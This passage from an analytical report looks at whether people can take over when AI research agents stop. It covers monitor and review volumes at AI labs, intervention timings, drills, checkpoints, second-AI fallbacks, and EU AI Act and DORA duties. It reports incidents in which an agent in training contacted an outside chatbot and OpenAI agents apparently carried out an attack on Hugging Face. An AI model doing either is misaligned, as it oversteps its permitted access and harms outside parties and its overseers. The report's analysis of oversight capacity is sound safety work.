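These rates roughly indicate where human skill is most at risk. People still have to intervene in most of the work on the systems that run models, so they keep practising it. They have much less reason to watch a training run themselves, so an engineer who has not watched one for a year may have to take over when the agent misses a fault. This prediction comes from the experiments on practice and skill, and OpenAI did not test it.

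The researchers' knowledge may be uneven in the same way. They told OpenAI that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind its recent GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models, although some of those working on pre-training, the first stage of training, had developed ideas with the company's coding agent, Codex. A researcher who takes over from an agent is therefore likely to know the project's aim and main idea, but probably not the details of how the agent carried out the work, including the attempts it abandoned.

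Agents are also replacing conversations between colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could bring experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Researchers also posted less in a main internal channel for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other channel staffed by people where they now ask those questions instead. This saves everyone time as long as the agents are working. But answering questions gave the experts practice and kept them aware of faults in other people's projects, and researchers would need those experts again if the agents stopped working.

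### Thirty thousand agents and fifty reviews a week

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 30,000 research and engineering agents were running at once in August 2026 on the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most. Automatic monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for a further automatic check, and people received about 50 of the most serious cases. These figures originally come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

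Pistillo and colleagues treat the two figures as covering the same platform, but 30,000 is the number of agents at a given moment and 50 is the number of cases that reach people in a week. Those cases are suspected misbehaviour, not unfinished tasks that somebody has to pick up. They also leave out the many other pieces of agent work that engineers presumably read as part of their jobs, so the figures don't show that people look at only 50 of 30,000 agents.

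A fairer comparison uses transcripts. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the monitors flag one or two in every thousand. Pistillo and colleagues infer that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so the safety reviewers see between one in a million and one in two million.

If 30,000 agents run all week, they work about five million hours, or three to six minutes for each of the 50 to 100 million transcripts. Either the two figures do not cover quite the same activity, or a long task is spread over many transcripts, in which case a reviewer who opens one sees only a small part of the task.

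Software makes nearly all the direct interventions. Anthropic's online monitor checks the agents' actions before they happen. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. Blocking an action doesn't require knowing how to finish the task, so such a monitor can support a human fallback but not replace one.

A human fallback for 30,000 agents could need thousands of people to meet the capacity condition. Suppose each agent hands work back once every 100 hours and each handback takes a person two hours. Both assumptions are generous compared with the earlier example of 200 agents. The agents would produce 300 handbacks an hour, enough to keep 600 people busy around the clock, which would take 2,520 people on 40-hour weekly contracts. If each agent handed work back once every 20 hours instead, the company would need 12,600 people.

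The safety reviewers could take on almost none of this work. Assuming they spend two hours on each of their 50 cases, putting those 100 hours into handbacks instead would let them keep up only if each agent handed work back about once every eleven and a half years. Nobody has proposed using them this way, and the engineers who started the agents are the more obvious fallback. But agents' questions already fill those engineers' working day, and they would have to find the 600 people's worth of time within it.

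A fault that stopped every agent at once would be worse. If there were 30,000 separate tasks, each took a person two hours to pick up, and harm began after eight hours, the company would need 7,500 people immediately. The number of tasks is probably smaller, because OpenAI's count of the agents a researcher runs at once includes agents started by other agents to help them. If ten agents worked on each task, there would be 3,000 tasks and the company would need 750 people. That assumes one person can pick up the work of ten agents as quickly as the work of one, which is doubtful.

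Little is known about how good the human reviews are. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic did not test its human review step extensively, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. The number of reviews indicates how busy the reviewers are, but not whether they would recognise a serious fault, let alone repair it.

### The time needed to stop agents and reconstruct their work

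Few companies have published timings for real interventions. One exception is an incident in September 2026, when an agent in training at OpenAI managed to contact an outside chatbot. According to the timings that Pistillo and colleagues quote, a monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

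On the time condition, detection took 15 minutes, the alert took three, and orientation and action took 150. That last stage took more than eight times as long as the first two together, even though the only action was to end the run and nobody had to continue its work. Some of the 150 minutes may have been spent deciding whether to stop the run rather than understanding what had happened, and a single incident cannot establish a typical time. Still, the delay resembles the driving experiments, in which people touched the controls long before they had recovered control. A company that measured only the time until somebody opened the alert would have recorded 18 minutes out of a total of 168.

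Anthropic's manual reviews are slower, but almost always happen within a week of the work. That is soon enough to spot a pattern of bad behaviour and change the monitors, but far too late for a half-converted database with a billing run that night. Reviewers would also fall behind in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take 100 weeks to read at 50 a week, although they accept that reviewers could work faster under pressure.

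The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, suggests how long people need to reconstruct the work of many agents. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, and it then temporarily shut down the service in which its agents trained. METR published an independent investigation on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

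One person spending a minute on each item would need 1,167 hours, or about 29 working weeks, to read them all. Investigators can avoid this by searching the record and dividing it among themselves. They also only need to find out who did what and why, and can stop when the explanation is good enough. In a handback, the person who takes over the unfinished work of many agents must also decide which results to keep and what to do next.

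The volume of messages is more relevant to ordinary handbacks than the week before OpenAI identified its agents, because an operator usually knows which agent has failed. A person can at least follow the trajectory of a single agent working alone from beginning to end. But when hundreds of agents exchange messages, a decision may depend on something another agent wrote hours earlier, and no single trajectory contains the whole reason for it.

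### Outages as unplanned withdrawals

AI services also fail for reasons unrelated to the task. The outages of 24 February and 3 September 2026 cut users off from AI tools without warning. Outages are useful for studying fallbacks because they interrupt easy and difficult tasks alike, whereas agents tend to hand back the difficult ones.

An outage can disrupt a lot of work for heavy users. A later study by Anthropic, which covered about 400,000 sessions, found that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, or four hours a day over a five-day week.

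A developer's complaint that work stopped during an outage is anecdotal, and it doesn't show why the work stopped. She may no longer have been able to write the code herself, or she may just as easily have spent two hours answering email because she expected the agent to return and finish the job faster than she could. When an outage is short, waiting is often the best decision, even for someone who could still do the work.

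A researcher could obtain a measurement with the same kind of subtraction as in the proposed experiment on delegation, comparing heavy users of AI with people who seldom use it:

effect = (heavy users during − heavy users before) − (light users during − light users before).

Suppose heavy users normally finish ten code changes a day and finish six during the outage, while light users go from five to four. Heavy users drop by four and light users by one, so the effect is three fewer changes a day.

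The result would still not measure lost skill, because an engineer who has forgotten nothing will also produce less without a tool that speeds up her work. To separate lost skill from the loss of the tool, the researcher would need to know how much the heavy users produced before they started using agents. Counting code changes also misses the hours engineers spend working out what a stopped agent was doing, which is the part of the outage most like a handback.

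People may also switch to another model instead of working without one. OpenAI saw a similar substitution in August, when it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, its researchers cut the computing power they gave the restricted model in one kind of training by a further 59.2%. They gave 17.2% more to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. Those figures are about training models, not using them at work, but a developer who loses one coding agent can just as easily open a competitor's. An outage at one company therefore shows less than the full effect of losing all agents.

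Switching to another agent is a reasonable fallback in an outage, because an outage doesn't make people distrust the model. But the second agent still needs the first one's context. If the only copy of the trajectory is on the failed servers, neither an agent nor a person can read it until the service returns, so a person taking over before then has only the files to start from.

Surveys give some idea of how much people would lose if AI agents were withdrawn for longer. OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Infobae reports that in another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. These are opinions about hypothetical trades from people who build the technology and have unusually good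 access to it.

Taken literally, the median answer means that these researchers value a team of ten without agents no more than a team of six with them. If output grew in proportion to headcount, a team of ten that lost its agents would need six or seven more people to maintain its output. It would need them as soon as the agents stopped, and the new people would know nothing about the unfinished work.

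## Proposals and rules for keeping people able to take over

A company that wants people to take over when its AI agents stop has to prepare those people while the agents are still running, because it cannot expect anyone recruited that day to understand the unfinished work. Researchers have proposed ways to prepare people, from regular manual work to better takeover controls, but most of the supporting evidence comes from older kinds of automation.

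### Practising the work by hand

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. If managers found that laughable, they would have to provide simulator practice instead. Operators may want the practice. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to keep operators from switching the process to manual.

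Mitchell and colleagues propose much the same for people who oversee agents. Users would regularly do their underlying task without AI, or rotate between doing it with and without assistance. This also protects the organisation, which could otherwise be left with nobody who understands the work well enough to oversee it.

The kind of practice matters as well as the amount. The airline pilots in Casner's study could still fly by hand but had trouble working out where they were and what had gone wrong. Engineers probably need to practise diagnosing faults and continuing somebody else's plan. An engineer who spends every Friday morning writing small new programs may still be unready to repair a half-finished migration.

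Bainbridge recommended simulators to give people experience of rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. She thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people needed a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. A plant had to buy a realistic simulator, whereas a software company can make its own cheaply by saving a program, its data and the agent's trajectory at the moment the agent failed, then giving the copy to an engineer who has never seen the case.

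Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. The Air France crew's simulator exercise may have been too specific to help them with the real fault.

The main drawback of practice is the working time it takes, which may rise as agents improve. Operators who deal with alarms all day get practice from their ordinary work. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. This is a reason to raise the training budget when handbacks fall by half, though a manager might want to halve it. It is unclear how much practice would be enough for an engineer. The comparison of pilots with different amounts of recent flying found only a correlation.

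### Drills that withdraw the agents

A drill can test the whole fallback at once. The company stops some working agents, has people take over their tasks, and records how long the people take to make sound decisions and how many tasks they bring to a safe state. It gives no warning, because people who knew the date could read the agents' trajectories beforehand and look better prepared than they are. Early drills can use a copy of a single task so that mistakes do no harm. Later drills can stop a whole team's agents together, which also shows whether anybody has decided which tasks come first.

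A team of ten that spends four hours on a drill every three months uses 160 working hours a year, or only about 1% of its time. The best evidence for drills is that drivers were one second faster the second time they took over. This doesn't show that a drill on one task prepares people for a different one, so the company would need to vary the tasks.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors, or canaries, in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. An overseer who misses one could be given a break, different duties or retraining. Bainbridge considered a similar idea and rejected it, because operators who saw the computer fail more often than it actually did would stop trusting it. A company could limit this loss of trust by telling people afterwards which errors it had planted. Canaries also test only whether overseers notice faults, not whether they could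 finish the work themselves.

### Keeping the context within reach

An agent can stop at the end of each stage and write down the goal, the current state, its decisions, what has failed and what remains to be done. The best evidence for a fixed format comes from HSC-Bench, where structured notes usually helped AI models take over from other models. A person taking over could also be asked to repeat the main points, as in hospital handovers that use I-PASS.

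The reasons for a decision are easiest to record when the agent makes it. In the payment migration, a useful entry would be: "Refunds wait in a queue because the provider's test service limits requests. The alternative was to send them immediately. Nobody has checked the limit on the live service." A newcomer would know from the last sentence what to investigate first.

Agents can easily write such notes, but somebody has to read them. If each agent produced an hourly checkpoint that took five minutes to read, a supervisor of four agents would spend 20 minutes of every hour reading. With sixteen agents, each hour's checkpoints would take 80 minutes to read, so the supervisor could never keep up. Longer intervals between checkpoints reduce the reading but leave the supervisor's knowledge further out of date.

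Mitchell and colleagues propose batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together. A reviewer who sees a new database column beside the code that uses it can judge whether they fit. This works only if the unit is small enough to follow, so an operator might have to divide a task in a way that slows the agent down.

Other interface features make people think before they approve. A system can ask users to record their own decision before it shows them the agent's recommendation, or ask what evidence would change their mind. Someone who has chosen between two designs will probably remember the reasons better than someone who clicked "accept". But Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Bainbridge describes a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operator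 still made the decisions and checking the computer added to the workload. Such questions therefore seem best reserved for decisions that would be hard to reconstruct later.

Managers could also watch for reviews that take less and less time while approval rates stay the same, which might mean people have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may game any measure used to judge them. A reviewer can easily leave a page open for ten minutes without looking at it.

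Enforced breaks and shifts deal with fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues suggest sharing the oversight of long tasks among several people, so that nobody has to stay alert throughout. Shifts also help with a handback because more than one person knows the task, but every change of shift is itself a handover in which people can lose information.

The person taking over also needs to be able to open the notes. Bainbridge worried that operators who had learned to work from computer-generated displays might lose those displays in an emergency. She passed on a suggestion to wire the main readings directly to the control panel and leave the finer detail to the computer. A company that uses agents could keep the latest checkpoint and trajectory on its own servers, in a format people can read without the agent. This costs little and would help in any outage at the AI supplier.

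### Earlier alerts and staged transfer

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Since an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it, she argued that the system should also watch for unusual movements in what it controls. An equivalent monitor for an agent would count repeated commands, skipped steps and replaced sources, and raise an alert before the agent stops without finishing the task.

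In the earlier example of a half-converted customer database, the fallback needed six hours and 15 minutes but had only six hours. Cutting detection from an hour to 15 minutes would reduce the total to five and a half hours, so the repair would finish in time even though the person worked no faster. But more sensitive monitors raise more false alarms, and Bainbridge warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights confuses operators. If an expired password stops 200 agents, one alert naming the password is far more useful than 200 alerts.

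A handback can also happen in stages. The agent could first give up the power to make irreversible changes but keep running tests and answering questions, and the person would then take over one part of the task at a time. Bainbridge notes that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, and that they must know which tasks the computer is handling. Otherwise they face the confusion of a human team with no clear division of responsibility, as in the Air France cockpit. A staged handback therefore needs a visible list of who is responsible for each part. Staged handback won't work if the agent has crashed or the operator no longer trusts it.

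Some agent interfaces already have takeover controls. Feng and colleagues propose regulating these controls so that developers can't remove them for convenience or under market pressure, much as several countries require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. National AI safety institutes could check that the controls work.

Feng and colleagues would regulate first where developers have the least commercial reason to act. A takeover button makes a product easier to use, so by that test it is not the most urgent target. It gives a person control at once, but they still have to learn what the agent was doing. A clear account of which actions are still in progress and a safe way to undo recent ones might deserve attention sooner, because customers may not notice they are missing until an agent fails. Feng and colleagues studied the design of these interfaces and recommend testing their effects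 on users, including unintended ones.

### Limits on agents per person

An operator can work out a limit on simultaneous tasks by rearranging the capacity condition for a shared fault:

tasks per person ≤ hours before harm / hours per handback.

If each handback takes two hours and harm begins after eight hours, a person responsible for 16 tasks can take over only four in time. The limit only needs to count tasks that cannot wait, so a researcher could reasonably run 16 agents if 12 of them could stop safely for a week. Making work safe to pause is often cheaper than hiring more people to meet the condition.

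The limit also depends on who counts as qualified. A job title is weak evidence, and success in a recent drill on the same kind of work is much better. If only five of a company's 20 engineers can continue an agent's database work, the company's limit of 20 urgent database tasks at once is based on those five.

A fixed ratio may be too strict on a quiet day and too loose on a bad one. Bainbridge describes an experiment by Chu and Rouse in which a computer took over decisions once the operator had a certain number of tasks waiting. An agent system could use the same signal and start no new work for anyone who has a handback waiting. That would stop a backlog from growing but would do little about a fault that halts every agent at once, and the Waymo backlog showed how quickly simultaneous requests can overwhelm people.

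Keeping enough people to take over when all the agents fail is expensive, and the review of the British air traffic failure concluded that a full manual backup was not worth the cost. A company that reaches the same conclusion should say in advance which tasks it will let fail. It can also reduce the chance that one fault stops all its agents by updating them in groups, so that it can catch a bad update after it stops 20 agents and before it reaches the other 180.

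### A second AI system as the first receiver

Another approach is to hand failed work to a different AI system and bring in a person only if that system also fails. The second system can start within seconds, read the first system's whole trajectory, and run in as many copies as there are failed tasks. If speed and scale are the problem, it is the only fallback likely to match the first system.

The main objection is that both systems may fail for the same reason, as the British air traffic computer and its backup did. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest how much this could matter for agents, since the agent always failed on about a third of the tasks, sometimes failed on another third and never failed on the rest. Suppose it succeeds exactly half the time on each mixed task. It then fails half of all attempts, and two thirds of those failures are on tasks it never completes. A fresh copy would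 rescue only

1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

of the failed attempts. An operator who assumed that failures were independent would have expected it to rescue half.

One alternative to a human fallback is another company's model, which might succeed where the first always fails. The operator can test this by giving both models the same tasks and counting how often both fail on the same task. Different models could still learn similar mistakes from similar training data, and an error in the project's instructions would mislead both. The second model may also accept a mistaken explanation that the first left in the trajectory. Giving the second model only the goal and the current files at first would reduce that risk, but it would lose some of the benefit of reading the trajectory.

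The two systems may also be unavailable at the same time. Models from different companies can run in the same data centre, and both agents might use the same login service. A second supplier protects against an outage only if the receiver has its own access to the files, the tools and the trajectory. Even then, the HSC-Bench results showed that a full record doesn't guarantee a good takeover.

A narrower job would suit the second system better. It could stop the damage, restore a saved version where possible and prepare a report, while a person decides whether the work should continue. An operator needs less trust in a system that can only pause jobs and restore files than in one that can finish a migration. The narrower job is also closer to the backup's role in runtime assurance. The "guardian agents" that Mitchell and colleagues discuss instead watch for signs that human oversight is weakening,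 and alert or help the user.

Having a second AI system take handbacks first makes it harder to keep people ready. Suppose that at the invented company with 200 agents and ten handbacks an hour, the second system resolves eight of the ten. People then receive two an hour, and at two hours each, that is enough work for four people instead of 20. A manager may be tempted to cut the staff to four. If one fault then stops both systems, those four people face 400 hours of work from the 200 agents, or 100 hours each. They will also have had less practice than the original 20, mostly on unusually difficult cases. A second AI system can therefore make ordinary failures much easier to handle but a rare shared failure worse. The company can avoid this by sending people some of the handbacks that the second system could have resolved.

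### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act is the most prominent law on human oversight of AI. Its *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

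The requirement for a safe state is useful because a plain off switch might leave a database half converted. But the article does not require anyone to show that they can finish the work. Its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and stopping a system will often do that. If stopping is itself dangerous, as it might be for a system that decides which patients a hospital treats first, one could argue that a halt is safe only if staff can continue the work themselves. Providers and regulators are left to settle that, since the measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

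*Recital 73*, a passage from the Act's explanatory preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that oversight measures should, where appropriate, include built-in limits that the system cannot override. That would support automatically blocking irreversible actions, so that a person has the time they need to take over.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think a system presents certain risks, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act can therefore cause a handback, or many at once, without requiring a plan for the unfinished work.

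Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs under their control for at least six months. This helps preserve context, but a log of every command may still omit the reasons and could be hard to read in the hours available. Evidence of competence can also be weak. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from a privacy professionals' association, reports that firms often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A drill would show whether the person named on the chart can do the work.

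These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems because a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the 2027 date.

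The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, largely exempts high-risk systems already in use before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The regulation also softens a more general duty on companies, which previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI and now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

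Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose, so many agents will fall outside the article. According to IAPP, uses such as ranking job applicants and assessing creditworthiness need closer examination than a chatbot that answers employees' general questions. The same model could be high-risk when it ranks applicants but not when it rewrites an online shop's code, even if the shop's programmers would be less able than recruiters to take over.

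### What financial firms must prepare for

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to prepare for the loss of technology suppliers. If a supplier's service supports a critical or important function, the firm needs an exit strategy that covers both the supplier's failure and a decline in service quality. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its own business or harming the continuity and quality of its services to clients. It must document the exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically.

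The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. For a bank that relies on agents, the data should include the trajectories of unfinished tasks. DORA also requires firms to consider whether they depend on a supplier that would be hard to replace, or on several closely connected ones. A bank that named two AI systems from the same company as each other's fallback should discover the weakness when it assesses this dependence.

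Suppose a bank's agents are halfway through investigating 400 suspicious payments when their supplier fails. A plan to sign a new contract within three months would not help with payments that need a decision tomorrow. DORA separately requires contingency measures to keep the business running, which could include a trained human team or consist only of a second AI supplier. DORA is stricter than Article 14 of the EU AI Act about continuing the work, but it doesn't require a person to be able to do it.

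Firms other than the very smallest must also run appropriate tests at least once a year on every system that supports a critical or important function. The Act lists scenario-based tests among the options, so a bank could withdraw its agents for an afternoon as one of these tests. But it could also pass technical tests every year without finding out whether its staff can investigate a payment unaided.

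As a last resort, authorities can order financial firms to suspend their use of a critical supplier's service until the supplier has dealt with the risks the authorities identified. Every firm under the order would then look for a replacement at the same time. An exit plan that works for one bank may fail if 50 banks need the same alternative supplier or the same temporary staff.

### Whether the precautions cancel the gains

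The most serious practical objection to these measures is that they lose the time that agents save. Companies use agents because they are fast and work in large numbers, and several of the measures reduce their speed or number. A limit of four urgent tasks per person could prevent most of a company's planned expansion.

The cost depends heavily on how a measure is designed. Suppose an engineer produces five times as much with agents as without them. If she spends 10% of her time working by hand, her output falls from 5 to

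0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6,

a loss of 8%. If the company instead makes her do one task in ten by hand, and the tasks are of equal size, her output falls to

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/5) ≈ 3.6,

a loss of 29%, because that single task takes up more than a third of her time. With agents that multiply her output by 20, the first rule would cost about 9.5% and the second 66%. A company should therefore reserve a share of working hours for practice, and not a share of the work.

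Some precautions are far less burdensome than that. Storing the trajectory outside the supplier's servers, recording reasons and blocking a few irreversible actions barely slow an agent down. These precautions may be enough for work that can stop and restart without harm. For example, a company that can discard a failed draft and request another has little reason to train a person to replace the agent that wrote it.

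Another version of the objection is that better agents will make human fallbacks unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply to a related argument, that well-aligned AI will no longer need oversight, by pointing out that it relies on advances nobody has demonstrated. A power cut or an order from a regulator can also stop even a perfectly aligned agent.

The objection is sometimes correct. If a task causes harm within minutes of stopping and hundreds of agents perform it, a sufficient human fallback might cost more than the agents save. The company then has to change the task so that it can stop safely, find an automatic backup or leave the work to people. But it may prefer to accept the risk, especially if customers or the public would bear much of the harm. This is the best reason for regulators to require proof of a working fallback rather than leave the decision entirely to the company.

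The table shows which requirements each measure serves. A dash in the last column means the support comes from other fields or from argument.

| Measure | Context | Speed and scale | Skill | Tests or records involving agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work and simulator practice | No | Indirectly | Yes | – |
| Drills without the AI | Tests it | Tests it | Yes | – |
| Structured checkpoints | Yes | Shorter orientation | No | Tested with AI models taking over, not people |
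| Decisions recorded with reasons | Yes | Shorter orientation | No | – |
| Batch review and questions before approval | Yes | Slows the agent | Partly | – |
| Rotation to unassisted work | No | No | Yes | – |
| Shifts and breaks | Partly | Less fatigue | No | – |
| Earlier alerts | No | Yes | No | Monitors in use, with detection timed in one OpenAI incident |
| Staged transfer | Yes | Partly | No | – |
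| Takeover controls | No | Partly | No | In use, but Feng and colleagues did not test their effects on users |
| Limits on urgent tasks per person | Partly | Yes | No | – |
| Second AI system | Can read the record | Yes | May reduce practice | Takeovers between models tested, but not with a person above them |
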